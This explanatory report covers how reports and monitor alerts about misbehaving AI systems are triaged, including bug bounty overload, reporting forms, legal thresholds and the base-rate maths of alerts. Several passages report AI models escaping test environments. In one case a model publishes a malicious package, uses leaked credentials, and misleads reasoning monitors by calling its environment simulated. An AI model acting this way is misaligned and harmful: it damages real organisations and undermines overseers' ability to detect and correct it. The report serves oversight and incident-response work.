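# Triage overload and reviewer fatigue in AI safety incident intake

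## How reports and alerts about AI systems reach a human reviewer

AI safety incident intake is the work of receiving reports and automated alerts about AI systems that misbehave, and deciding what to do with each one. AI developers, regulators and a few public databases of AI failures do this work. Each case needs triage, a quick first judgement of whether it is real, how serious it is and who should handle it. When cases arrive faster than human reviewers can read them, the overload creates a backlog in which a serious case may sit unread. Fatigue can also lead reviewers to close a harmful case after they have closed hundreds of harmless ones in a row.

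### Flaws, incidents, alerts and alignment problems

Organisations use basic terms such as "flaw" and "incident" inconsistently. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as any condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows a violation of a safety, security or similar policy, whether or not harm has followed. For example, an AI browsing agent has a flaw if hidden text on a web page can make it leak its user's data, even if nobody has lost anything yet. An incident is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes one in which a Claude model, during a test, broke into a real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim,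 2026) also counts near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, and reports that there was no consensus definition as of July 2025.

Human reviewers receive reports from people and alerts from automated monitors. One of Anthropic's monitors watches models under test. When a model tries to break out of its test environment, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

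An alignment problem is conduct by the model itself that its developers did not intend and would not approve of, as distinct from a fault in the surrounding software. In another case from Anthropic's post, Claude Mythos 5 was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, which required it to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The model registered an account with PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's leaked credentials to get further into its infrastructure. Although the open connection was an operational fault, the model's willingness to carry on was an alignment problem.

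### Four streams into the queue

Users and independent researchers send outside reports through channels ranging from an email inbox to a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding faults. Anthropic lists a safety email address for users among its voluntary commitments, alongside bounties run through the platform HackerOne. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for abuse and safety risks that fall short of a conventional security vulnerability. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that their forms had between 7 and 53 fields and that only three of the systems accept anonymous reports. According to Longpre and Appel in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a bare email address is worse still because it supports neither triage nor anonymous follow-up while the developer reproduces and repairs the flaw. Stanford HAI's *A Framework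 to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) reports that researchers tend to email a developer and never hear of the flaw again, or post it on social media.

Automated monitors produce the alerts by scanning transcripts (records of a model's messages, reasoning and actions), either live or later. Coverage can be incomplete. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that before the summer of 2026 the company watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but mostly ran automated reviews after the fact on only a sample of evaluation transcripts. Anthropic's monitors also flag defective training environments (the practice tasks on which models learn), and a person has to judge each flag.

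Far fewer reports come from employees. Anthropic has committed to three main channels through which staff can raise safety concerns, including an emergency alerting system and a general forum. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, protects employees who report certain dangers, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that the law does not protect outside firms that evaluate models from retaliation, and that it is unclear what happens after someone makes a report.

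Reports also go to regulators and incident databases. Wei and Heim counted four jurisdictions with reporting mandates specific to general-purpose AI as of November 2025: China, the European Union, California and South Korea. New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In California, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents. The statute, as published by Counsel Stack, sets a triage rule by stating that the office "shall" review developers' reports and "may" review the public's. How the office will sort the reports it receives has not been settled,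 and *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists the triage of incident information among the design choices that California faces.

Legal definitions also exclude some incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and entered the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the episode. Voluntary databases such as the AI Incident Database, which filter public submissions and publish the results, accept a wider range of cases. Wei and Heim consider these databases a good first step, but say they lack support from industry and government and often lack the detail needed to learn from an incident.

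### One report from receipt to closure

Suppose a researcher discovers that instructions planted in a web page can make one of OpenAI's browsing agents send a user's private data to a stranger, an attack known as prompt injection. The researcher submits a report to the Safety Bug Bounty. OpenAI's safety and security bounty teams share the triage and can pass reports between their two programmes. They check that the report is in scope. They would reject a report that someone had got the chatbot to use rude language, because the Safety Bug Bounty excludes such "jailbreaks".

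The next step is to check for duplicates. Two people who report the same bug in ordinary software usually describe the same broken function, but many people can report the same weakness in a language model using differently worded prompts. Security researchers consulted by Longpre and colleagues warned that these near-copies could flood a reporting system, and suggested software that compares reports by meaning instead of exact wording.

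A reviewer or engineer then tries to reproduce the behaviour. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it (through a website, programming interface or another company's product) and the location. Most forms ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box, so the reviewer or engineer may have to write back to the reporter for missing details and wait for a reply. For prompt injection, OpenAI requires the attack to work at least 50% of the time.

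If the attack works, the reviewer rates its severity. Academic researchers in the same consultation wanted separate ratings for harm to the individual and harm to society, since a model's habit of flattering its users may look trivial in one conversation but do serious damage across millions. The rating helps determine who sees the case next, which might be a privacy team, a security team or senior management. If the case meets the legal definition of a critical safety incident, the 15-day reporting period has already begun. Engineers repair the fault by changing the product, adding a filter or retraining the model. Someone then checks the repair and closes the case, but in California a developer that learns more after reporting may file an amended report.

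OpenAI's announcement sets no deadline for any of these steps, and figures on how long each takes are scarce. Anthropic's July 2026 incidents are an exception, though they were found through an internal search rather than an outside report. The company began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified three incidents by the next day. It notified its evaluation partner and the affected organisations on 27 July and published on 30 July. Working out why the models had acted that way took far longer. Anthropic released a full alignment assessment only after a further post at the end of August, and it has since signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for an investigation initially set to last eight weeks. Repairs can also be slow. When defects in its training environments began to outpace its checks, Anthropic froze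 all changes to them for about a month in April 2026 and required every repaired environment to pass a new certification.

### Right and wrong answers

A monitor that decides whether to flag each case is right when it flags a serious case or leaves a harmless one alone, and wrong when it flags a harmless case or misses a serious one. In an invented example, a monitor reads 10,000 transcripts, 10 of which contain something serious.

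| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Serious (10)** | 8 true positives | 2 misses |
| **Not serious (9,990)** | 192 false positives | 9,798 correct dismissals |

The base rate is the share of all cases that are serious, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. Sensitivity is the share of serious cases that the monitor flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are serious, here 8 of 200, or 4%. This monitor catches most of the serious cases, but 24 of every 25 alerts a reviewer opens are not serious. The reviewer then sorts the 200 alerts and can make the same two kinds of mistake as the monitor, by escalating a harmless case or by dismissing one of the eight serious ones, which is then missed just as if the monitor had never flagged it.

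In actual searches, the share of false positives can be much higher. After July, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A deliberately broad first-stage scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, and a Claude model reviewed those. The search found the four incidents, comprising seven runs, that the company already knew of by then, and no others of similar severity. Nearly all the flagged transcripts were therefore false positives for the purpose of finding such incidents.

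An organisation can count its false positives because a reviewer has closed each one, but misses leave no entry in the queue. To estimate sensitivity, the organisation needs another source of truth, such as known cases planted in secret.

### What has to go right

An organisation catches a serious problem only if it observes the behaviour, a monitor or a person flags it, and a reviewer reads the flag in time to act and judges it correctly.

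Incidents can go unnoticed for mundane reasons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a setting meant only for internal use that turned off the blocking of harmful biological content along with the logging, so flagged traffic never reached a reviewer. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes that legal duties begin only when a company knows of an incident, so they do not help at this point. One of the four Claude incidents happened in January 2026 but was not discovered until August, because Anthropic's first search had missed a batch of transcripts.

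A monitor can fail to flag an incident even when it has the full record. Anthropic tested a new set of monitors, which read a model's written reasoning after the fact, on the Mythos 5 transcript. They would have missed the incident because the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, and the monitors accepted that description.

The malicious package was online for roughly an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it. A reviewer who opened the transcript the next morning could have understood what happened but would have been too late to prevent it. Even when a flag reaches a reviewer, the reviewer can misjudge it. Anthropic found that some of its reviewers had dismissed correct flags on training environments as false positives.

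### Why alignment problems are hard to verify

A conventional software bug usually recurs whenever someone supplies the same input, so an engineer can follow the reporter's steps to reproduce it and later to check the fix. Language models produce their output partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to harm on one run and not on the next. If a behaviour appears in half of all runs, and the runs are independent, five attempts have a 97% chance of showing it at least once. If it appears in one run in twenty, five attempts have a 77% chance of showing nothing, and a reviewer needs 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. Repeated attempts can take a long time, since the runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours each. Longpre and Appel therefore recommend that a flaw report state how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts. OpenAI's 50% bar makes sense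 for an attack that must work reliably to be worth using, but applied to alignment problems it would exclude rare behaviour that does great damage.

A single run can make a model look better than it is. In July, Anthropic took some comfort from an internal research model that had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. Researchers later re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, and it kept attacking in most of the new runs. The company now says the original stop "may have been a lucky outcome".

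Intent is even harder to judge. In a July post, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", arguing that the models had mistaken the real internet for part of the exercise. In its later assessment, it withdrew that reading and conceded that it should not have relied so heavily on what the model said it believed. The evidence against Mythos 5 came from experiments. When separate copies of the model were shown each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, they labelled 79% of it as coming from real systems; during the incident, the model had clearly done so for about 1% of its actions. When researchers added stronger signs at one decision point that the environment was real, the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its test environment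 stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the live internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. These results don't settle whether the model "knew", and Anthropic found no evidence that it was explicitly aware of being misleading. But a reviewer with an hour and a transcript would have had to rely on the model's own account.

Anthropic read the model's reasoning, asked it follow-up questions, edited and re-ran transcripts, and inspected its internal activity. It reports weaknesses in each method, so no single test could have replaced this work. For instance, models do not write down everything that affects their behaviour, and their answers change with the phrasing of the question. In a full simulated reconstruction of the incident, Mythos 5 took severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%, but the newer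 models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. That makes it hard to say how they would behave on the real internet, and therefore when anyone could close the case.

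## The rising volume of reports and the limits placed on it

Reviewers spend time on every report, true or false, so their workload depends as much on the number of reports as on the difficulty of checking each one. That number has risen steeply since 2024. The clearest figures come from software security, where companies and volunteer projects have taken reports from strangers for decades.

### Cheap to write, slow to disprove

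Casey Ellis helped build Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bug bounties for other companies. In *Needle problem?*, Ellis (2026) attributes the rise in reports to AI, which has made writing and sending them take almost no effort. Senders therefore have much less reason to care whether a report is right. Reviewers can close obvious junk quickly, but a skilled person needs about an hour to rule out a plausible report.

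An invented example shows how this changes the sender's incentives. Suppose a valid report earns $500 and takes a day to write, which the researcher values at $300. Writing it pays only if the chance of success is above 60% (300 ÷ 500). If an AI model cuts the cost to $1, the chance only has to be above 0.2%. At a 0.2% chance, a sender would spend $500 on 500 reports to win one $500 reward, and reviewers would spend about an hour ruling out each of the other 499. The same tools also help people find real flaws, and Ellis loosely estimates that good and bad reports have both increased tenfold.

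Ellis relays figures from a conference talk by Joe Miller about how Microsoft runs its queue. Submissions have risen tenfold to about 10,000 a month, and an engineer spends at least an hour confirming that a reported problem does not exist. The share of reports with nothing to fix peaked at 42% and has since fallen to 24%.

The work of ruling out empty reports still grew. A tenfold rise to 10,000 reports a month implies about 1,000 a month beforehand. If 42% of those had been empty, ruling them out at an hour each would have taken 420 hours a month. With 24% of 10,000 reports empty, the same work takes 2,400 hours a month, which is full-time work for 15 engineers. The empty share would have had to fall to 4.2% to keep the work at 420 hours.

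Better reports can even increase the work. Let N be the number of reports, f the share that are empty, a the hours it takes to rule out an empty report and b the hours it takes to deal with a real one. The total is N × (f × a + (1 − f) × b). If N stays the same, lowering f reduces the total only if b is smaller than a, and a real flaw often takes longer because someone has to rate it, repair it and warn users. Under the earlier assumptions, Microsoft's reports with something to fix would have risen from 580 to 7,600 a month.

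These figures are second-hand, and Ellis does not say when the 42% peak occurred. Microsoft's *Strengthening secure software at global scale* (2026), published in April, mentions only "thousands" of reports a year and plans to automate some of the checking. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026), the company paid bounties on 2,531 reports in the year to June 2026, or about 211 a month. The periods differ, and Microsoft can repair a flaw without owing a bounty, but the gap between 211 and 10,000 suggests that most reports now earn no reward.

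### Bad reports, then good ones

The open-source project curl received a surge of bad reports, then a larger surge of good ones. Its data transfer software has an estimated 30 billion installations, but under its disclosure policy only a handful of trusted people receive private reports. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, recounts in *The pressure* and the posts before it that the project opened a bounty in 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In the early years, somewhat more than 15% of submissions were real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%.

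The project tried milder measures before it ended its bounty on 31 January 2026. It added a form that required reporters to declare any use of AI, but according to the Linux news site LWN, people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Public shaming helped a little. The project also banned reporters, but they could open a new account the next day.

Reports fell off for a few weeks while curl took them through GitHub, the site that hosts its code. In March the project went back to HackerOne, still without rewards, and reports increased again, this time with better quality. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the new rate at about double that of 2025 and the share of reports confirmed at 15–16%. By May the rate was four to five times that of 2024, or more than one report a day. The closure probably did little to improve quality. In etn.se's *New problem*, Stenberg attributes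 the improvement mainly to better AI tools and says countless other projects saw the same change.

About 15 of every 100 reports curl received in 2024 were vulnerabilities. At 4.5 times the volume and the same share, the maintainers have about 68 flaws to repair and 382 reports to turn away, more than four times as many of each. Each confirmed flaw needs a patch, a search for the change that introduced it, a public advisory and a conversation with the reporter. In May, Stenberg was spending almost every day on the list and was worried about colleagues' health.

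Even accurate reports can overwhelm a small team. curl had enrolled in a free service from Anthropic that scans important open-source software, and one morning in November the service sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards and proposed a patch that would have created the flaw it described. Finding 41 real problems in 45 reports is a good result by the usual standard, but the team worked on the reports for days, and 11 of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote. He thinks it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings continue to be this trivial.

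On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the bounty for its open-source software, which includes the programming language Go. The company blamed a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid", according to Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Reports that arrived before that date are unaffected, and some flaws can still be reported through Google's cloud bounty. The company has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

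Yet Stenberg says that invented reports to curl have practically stopped since the spring. One difference is that Google was still paying bounties. Bounties cannot be the whole explanation, because HackerOne's data for 2025 showed report volume rising at curl but staying flat or declining slightly at other open-source projects that paid them, such as Ruby and Rails. A company's size offers only limited protection. In May, Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) described the flood of reports as a much bigger problem for volunteer projects than for companies like Microsoft and Google, but five months later Google closed part of its own intake.

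### From security flaws to alignment problems

All of these queues handle security reports, so they are only a partial guide to alignment reports. A plausible account of a misbehaving model takes as little effort to generate as a plausible software bug, so the same imbalance could appear wherever a developer accepts reports from the public. But a working demonstration can often settle a security report quickly, whereas an alignment report may need dozens of runs and a judgement about intent. Disproving one probably takes more than an hour. Reports sent to an email address for safety concerns also earn no reward, so people have less reason to send junk. And much of a developer's intake comes from its own monitors, whose output the developer can raise or lower.

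A public exercise in 2024 was closer to the alignment case. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Allen Institute for AI invited attendees of DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, to find flaws in its language model OLMo. Over two days, 495 participants prepared 200 reports, and a panel paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. The panel judged whether each reported problem was significant, was supported by the evidence and contradicted the model's published documentation.

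The documentation mattered because nobody can show that a model has violated its intended behaviour unless the developer has stated that behaviour. Even with a written standard, the panel had to make awkward judgements, because whether an answer was harmful could depend on why the user wanted it or where they lived. Some reports also reflected a mistake in the setup. The organisers had intended a separate safety filter to guarantee a refusal, but they connected it so that it only prompted OLMo to try again with instructions to refuse.

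McGregor and colleagues compare judging a report to a small peer review. The panel could not fully review all 200 reports, so it began with quick checks and went further only with reports that passed them. It sent most reports back at this first stage, most often because a participant had made the model misbehave once, in a known way, without showing that it failed systematically. A single bad answer from a model whose outputs are partly random may only reflect its known error rate.

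The panel also learned that rewards quickly change what people send. On the first day it introduced a $50 prize for an interesting single prompt, alongside $500 for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants realised that they could mass-produce jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, and claim $50 for each. By the end of the day the panel had made jailbreaks ineligible for the smaller prize. The small prize still helped one security engineer, who won $50 awards with single-prompt attacks, grew frustrated when the rule changed, then learned to demonstrate systematic failures and eventually earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues believe that the engineer would have quit without the early payments. They recommend that developers keep a way to recognise single examples but limit how many they accept.

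Much of this depended on having reviewers and reporters in the same room, where the organisers explained to individuals what a good report looked like. A developer with thousands of anonymous reporters would have to give that guidance through its forms, published examples and automatic replies.

### Limits on scope, money and senders

A scope rule excludes whole kinds of report, as Google's freeze and the DEF CON panel's change did. Reviewers can apply one in seconds, but it can exclude a serious case because of its category. Scope rules can also confuse reporters. Longpre and colleagues point out that Google defines four types of prompt attack on its AI products but accepts only three through its vulnerability programme, and sends complaints about harmful content elsewhere.

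Outside rules can limit how far an organisation narrows its scope. Many of the flaws people now report to curl depend on combinations of options that real applications are unlikely to use. Stenberg would like to refuse more of these reports and has raised the threshold for a low-severity vulnerability. But curl cannot ignore every minor flaw, because the international system that assigns vulnerability numbers has an appeals process, and another body would issue the number if curl refused.

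Bug bounty programs can change what they pay for reports instead of refusing them. The curl project stopped paying altogether. In August 2026, Google changed its rewards for Android and Chrome to pay most for difficult attacks that AI cannot yet produce and less for attacks that AI has made routine, according to The Next Web's *AI is flooding bug bounties*.

People have also suggested to Stenberg that curl charge for each submission. He objects that international payments and refund disputes would create more work, and that a fee would keep out some people with real findings, but he has not ruled it out. A refundable deposit would be easier on people who send accurate reports. With the invented figures above, a $50 deposit that the sender loses if the report is rejected would raise the minimum chance of success that makes a report worth sending from 0.2% to about 9% (51 ÷ 550). That would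 stop most of the spam in the example. But anyone whose correct report a tired reviewer dismissed would also lose the deposit, and that risk would be higher for people who send alignment reports, which are harder to prove.

Reputation systems use a sender's record to decide whose reports to accept or read first. Bugcrowd offers this to its commercial clients, and McGregor and colleagues wanted it at DEF CON after spot checks showed that some participants' arguments did not match their own data. But someone who finds one serious problem by chance may have no record. Reputation systems are also hard to combine with anonymity, which an employee or a cautious researcher may need.

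Rate limits restrict how often each person can report. Apple introduced a cap with a 30-day wait, and reporters who want to send more have to make a special request. The security firm Bynario had already filed 50 bugs in three weeks when it found a serious macOS flaw that gave remote attackers full control of the machine, and the cap stopped it from reporting the flaw promptly. Apple eventually contacted Bynario and fixed the flaw, but the case shows that a numerical cap can delay an important report because the reporter has already sent many others. A ban on AI-assisted reports would also have excluded this one, since Bynario used AI to find the flaw.

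Evidence requirements make the sender do some of the reviewer's work. Google now asks for short, concrete demonstrations instead of long write-ups. AI has made this requirement easier to meet. Stenberg says that producing a working demonstration was once a hard part of the job and now takes "a prompt or two". The requirement still saves reviewers time, because they can run a demonstration without first reading hundreds of lines of explanation. For reports about a language model, useful evidence would be a record of every attempt. At DEF CON the organisers logged all prompts and answers, so participants could not mislead the panel by submitting only the runs in which the model failed.

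### Forms and FLARE-AI

A reporting form determines how much a reviewer knows at the outset. For the *FLARE-AI* project, Longpre and colleagues surveyed the forms of 12 existing systems and built a new one. The number of required fields ranged from four on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to between 18 and 20, depending on the reporter's earlier answers, on the form used by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

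| Reporting system | Required fields | Total fields | Kinds of information covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | 5 | 9–20 | 10 |
| AI Incident Database | 7 | 19 | 9 |
| Google (AI bounty) | 8–9 | 10–12 | 12 |
| MITRE ATLAS | 15 | 53 | 19 |
| CISA | 18–20 | 28–45 | 17 |
| FLARE-AI | 6 | 17–30 | 22 |

OpenAI's form covers more kinds of information with seven fields than the AI Incident Database's does with 19. Many forms leave out details that reviewers need. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that knowing whether a flaw is already public, or about to be, is critical for deciding what to handle first. Only the forms from Google and the CERT Coordination Center, which helps organisations coordinate the disclosure of software flaws, collect this.

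In the consultation with 49 experts from 32 organisations, security researchers and developers disagreed about how much a report form should ask. Security researchers wanted a short form and warned that too many compulsory questions would put people off reporting. Developers wanted more detail, including the reporter's country for legal reasons and a way to find the exact session in which the problem occurred. A short form saves the reporter a few minutes but can leave the reviewer writing back for missing facts, while a long one may stop the reporter from submitting anything.

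FLARE-AI varies its questions according to the report. A reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already happened, whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw, and whether the case involves child sexual abuse material. If the case does involve such material, the form directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the material. The answers to the other two questions place the report in one of four types and determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are compulsory, and the optional path has up to 30.

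The form accepts flaws of every kind, which Longpre and colleagues expect will mean fewer real problems are turned away than under a narrow scope. It also lets a reporter send one report to several developers, government bodies and databases at once. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, say that notifying a dozen organisations separately could take a researcher a day or more. Sending a single report helps when the same attack works on many models. It is less work for the reporter, but each recipient must still do its own review. If 12 developers each spent an hour reviewing a mistaken report, it would use 12 hours of skilled time. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that, without proper access controls, people could abuse the distribution system.

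It is not known whether the form speeds up triage. Security researchers tested how easy prototypes were to fill in by reporting real flaws they had found earlier, and the team fixed points of confusion such as ambiguous terms and missing "unknown" options. Longpre and colleagues leave the form's effects on reporting rates and triage efficiency to future research. When Zhu and colleagues released the system in July 2026, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. A fair test would compare how long reviewers spend on each report, and what share of serious cases they catch, with and without the form.

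### The dispute over closing the door

The strain on reviewers is the main argument for restricting intake. In July 2026, curl's maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) describes almost immediate relief, as people rested and returned to parts of the software they had neglected. One report came by private email, and Stenberg ignored it. Paying customers saw no effect. The maintainers had expected a rush when they reopened, but they received seven reports in the first week, one of them a confirmed low-severity vulnerability (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*).

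A quiet month, however, is weak evidence that closing to reports is safe. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced curl's third high-severity flaw since 2021, or about one every two years, so most months would pass without one whether or not anyone was reading reports. The new flaw was serious enough for curl to bring its October release forward by a few weeks. A researcher who had found it in early July would have been told to come back in August. When the pause ended, Stenberg conceded that nobody yet knew whether attackers had gained an advantage during it.

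Ellis accepts restrictions as a temporary measure but calls them the wrong long-term answer. A real vulnerability is a risk whether or not the recipient has time to read the report. Ellis helped design Bugcrowd's triage queues on the principle that they should never turn away a real flaw. In Ellis's view, a false positive wastes an hour, while missing a real flaw leaves it unfixed and convinces the researcher that reporting is a waste of effort. The next person to find the flaw may prefer to exploit it. Ellis would use education and better tools to improve the reports people send, but would put most of the effort into prioritizing them. Microsoft's team reached a similar conclusion, because all later work depends on triage.

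But accepting a report helps only if someone reads it in time, and a researcher whose report is refused at least knows to try elsewhere. Ellis's position therefore depends on whether reviewers can pick out the serious cases much faster than they can fully investigate them. curl's experience suggests that in software security they often can. Stenberg says that over the past few years the team could quickly judge more than 90% of submissions to be below high severity, and that researchers almost never understate a problem.

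curl has since built its intake around that quick judgement. Since 26 October 2026 it has asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws openly on GitHub, and it keeps only the more serious ones private. Stenberg does not expect the work per report to shrink, but hopes that more people will share it. The price is that attackers can read about the lesser flaws before a repair reaches users.

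Alignment reports may be harder to sort by severity than security reports. A security researcher who can take over a machine knows the flaw is serious and has every reason to say so. A user who notices that a model gave a false account of its own actions may report it as a minor annoyance, or not at all. A developer that relied on the reporter's severity rating could send such reports to the back of the queue.

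### What the law requires developers to report

Regulators, by contrast, risk receiving too few reports. The law defines which incidents developers must report, and a high threshold can keep a regulator's queue short by excluding events the regulator would want to know about.

California's SB 53 sets such a threshold. It counts loss of control of a frontier model, and unauthorised access to or theft of the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), as critical safety incidents only if they cause death or bodily injury. It also counts harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and the conduct shows a materially greater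 catastrophic risk. An AI system could therefore break into another company's servers, injure nobody and stay below the threshold. The Hugging Face incident, for example, fell outside the law.

Other jurisdictions set different reporting thresholds and deadlines. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report after determining that an incident occurred, while California usually allows 15 days. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Its definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property or the environment and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so an incident can qualify even if nobody is injured. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models, providers should also file a first report within five days of a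 serious cybersecurity breach. None of the mandates that Wei and Heim counted was a US federal rule, and the American laws that followed also came from states.

Longpre and colleagues argue that people often do not report AI flaws at all, leave out critical information, or never reach the organisation that could act. Such underreporting can coexist with the high volume at Microsoft and curl, because bounties and AI tools bring in thousands of reports of software bugs, while a company may have no legal duty to disclose an incident like the one at Hugging Face. Lowering California's threshold to include break-ins that injure nobody would bring the state more warnings of such incidents. It would also give officials more to read, since the statute requires them to review every report a developer makes.

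## Rare problems, false positives and where to set the alert threshold

An alert threshold is the score above which a monitor sends a case to a reviewer, and a developer can change the threshold on its own monitors whenever it likes. In *RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for monitors, a language model reads a transcript and estimates, from 0 to 100, the probability that the user would want a flag for reward hacking. Reward hacking means gaming a test or a measure of success instead of doing the task. A developer that sends reviewers everything above 20 will catch more reward hacking than one that starts at 80, but its reviewers will also open more harmless transcripts. The number of extra harmless transcripts depends mostly on how rare the real cases are.

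### Why most alerts from a good monitor are false

Suppose a monitor reads N transcripts. Let p be the base rate, s the sensitivity and r the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless transcripts that the monitor flags. There are N × p serious transcripts, and the monitor flags N × p × s of them. There are N × (1 − p) harmless ones, and it flags N × (1 − p) × r of those. Dividing the serious flags by all flags gives the precision, and N cancels out:

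precision = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × r)

This is Bayes' rule applied to alerts. When serious transcripts are a tiny share (p) of the total, even a very small false positive rate (r) can flag more harmless transcripts than there are serious ones.

People easily confuse the false-positive rate with the share of alerts that are false. Stefan Axelsson, a computer security researcher, illustrates the difference with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

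Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this reasoning to software that detects computer break-ins. The example is a small office network that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so only 20 records in a million belong to an attack. One security officer, who probably has other duties, has to respond to the alarms. If the detector flags every attack record and one in 100,000 harmless ones, about 66% of its alarms are real. If it flags one in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% are real.

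Sensitivity affects precision much less. With the lower false-positive rate, a detector that recognises 70% of attacks instead of all of them still has a precision of 58%. Axelsson concluded that the limiting factor was a detector's ability to suppress false alarms. Several detectors in published tests had false-positive rates between ten and 1,000 times too high for this network. Axelsson assumed the attack frequency and called the probabilities subjective, but the argument holds for any rare event. More than two decades later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that the problem persisted and that people still had no clear idea how low a "low" false-alarm rate must be.

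### Ten million transcripts

Consider a developer with 10 million transcripts, 10 of which contain something serious. Its monitor has a loose setting and a strict one.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Serious cases flagged (expected) | 9.5 | 8 |
| False positives | about 10,000 | about 1,000 |
| Precision | about 0.1% | about 0.8% |
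| Review time at 10 minutes per flag | about 1,670 hours | about 170 hours |

Both settings would look excellent in a laboratory test with equal numbers of serious and harmless transcripts. In use, a reviewer on the strict setting opens about 126 flags for each serious case. The loose setting finds 1.5 more serious cases on average and adds about 9,000 flags, so each extra case takes about 6,000 reviews, or 1,000 hours of work at ten minutes per review. The average number of reviews per case doesn't show this, because most serious cases are relatively easy to find and the last few take many more reviews.

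A base rate of one in a million may be too high. The seven runs that Anthropic identified among 481 million transcripts amount to about one in 69 million.

The trade-off between missed cases and false alarms is worse when a monitor or reviewer can barely tell serious cases from harmless ones. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, had an expert carry out 10 AI safety experiments honestly and then produce 12 sabotaged versions. Twenty-five auditors had AI assistance and 90 minutes per audit to estimate the probability that an experiment was sabotaged. A threshold of 54% caught 51% of the sabotaged experiments and wrongly flagged 31% of the honest ones. Lowering the threshold to 30% caught 82% of the sabotaged experiments but wrongly flagged 73% of the honest ones.

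The lower threshold therefore flagged another 31% of the audits of sabotaged work and another 42% of the audits of honest work, so an estimate between 30% and 54% was, if anything, slight evidence that the work was honest. With only 104 audits, this difference may be chance, but no threshold would have made these estimates useful for finding rare sabotage. Shenoy and colleagues calculate that if 1% of real experiments were sabotaged, only about 1.6% of the audits above a 50% threshold would involve sabotage.

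### Weighing a false positive against a miss

Signal detection theory, the mathematics of picking out a signal from noise, gives a rule for when a flag is worth raising. Let x be the monitor's score for a transcript. Flag the transcript when

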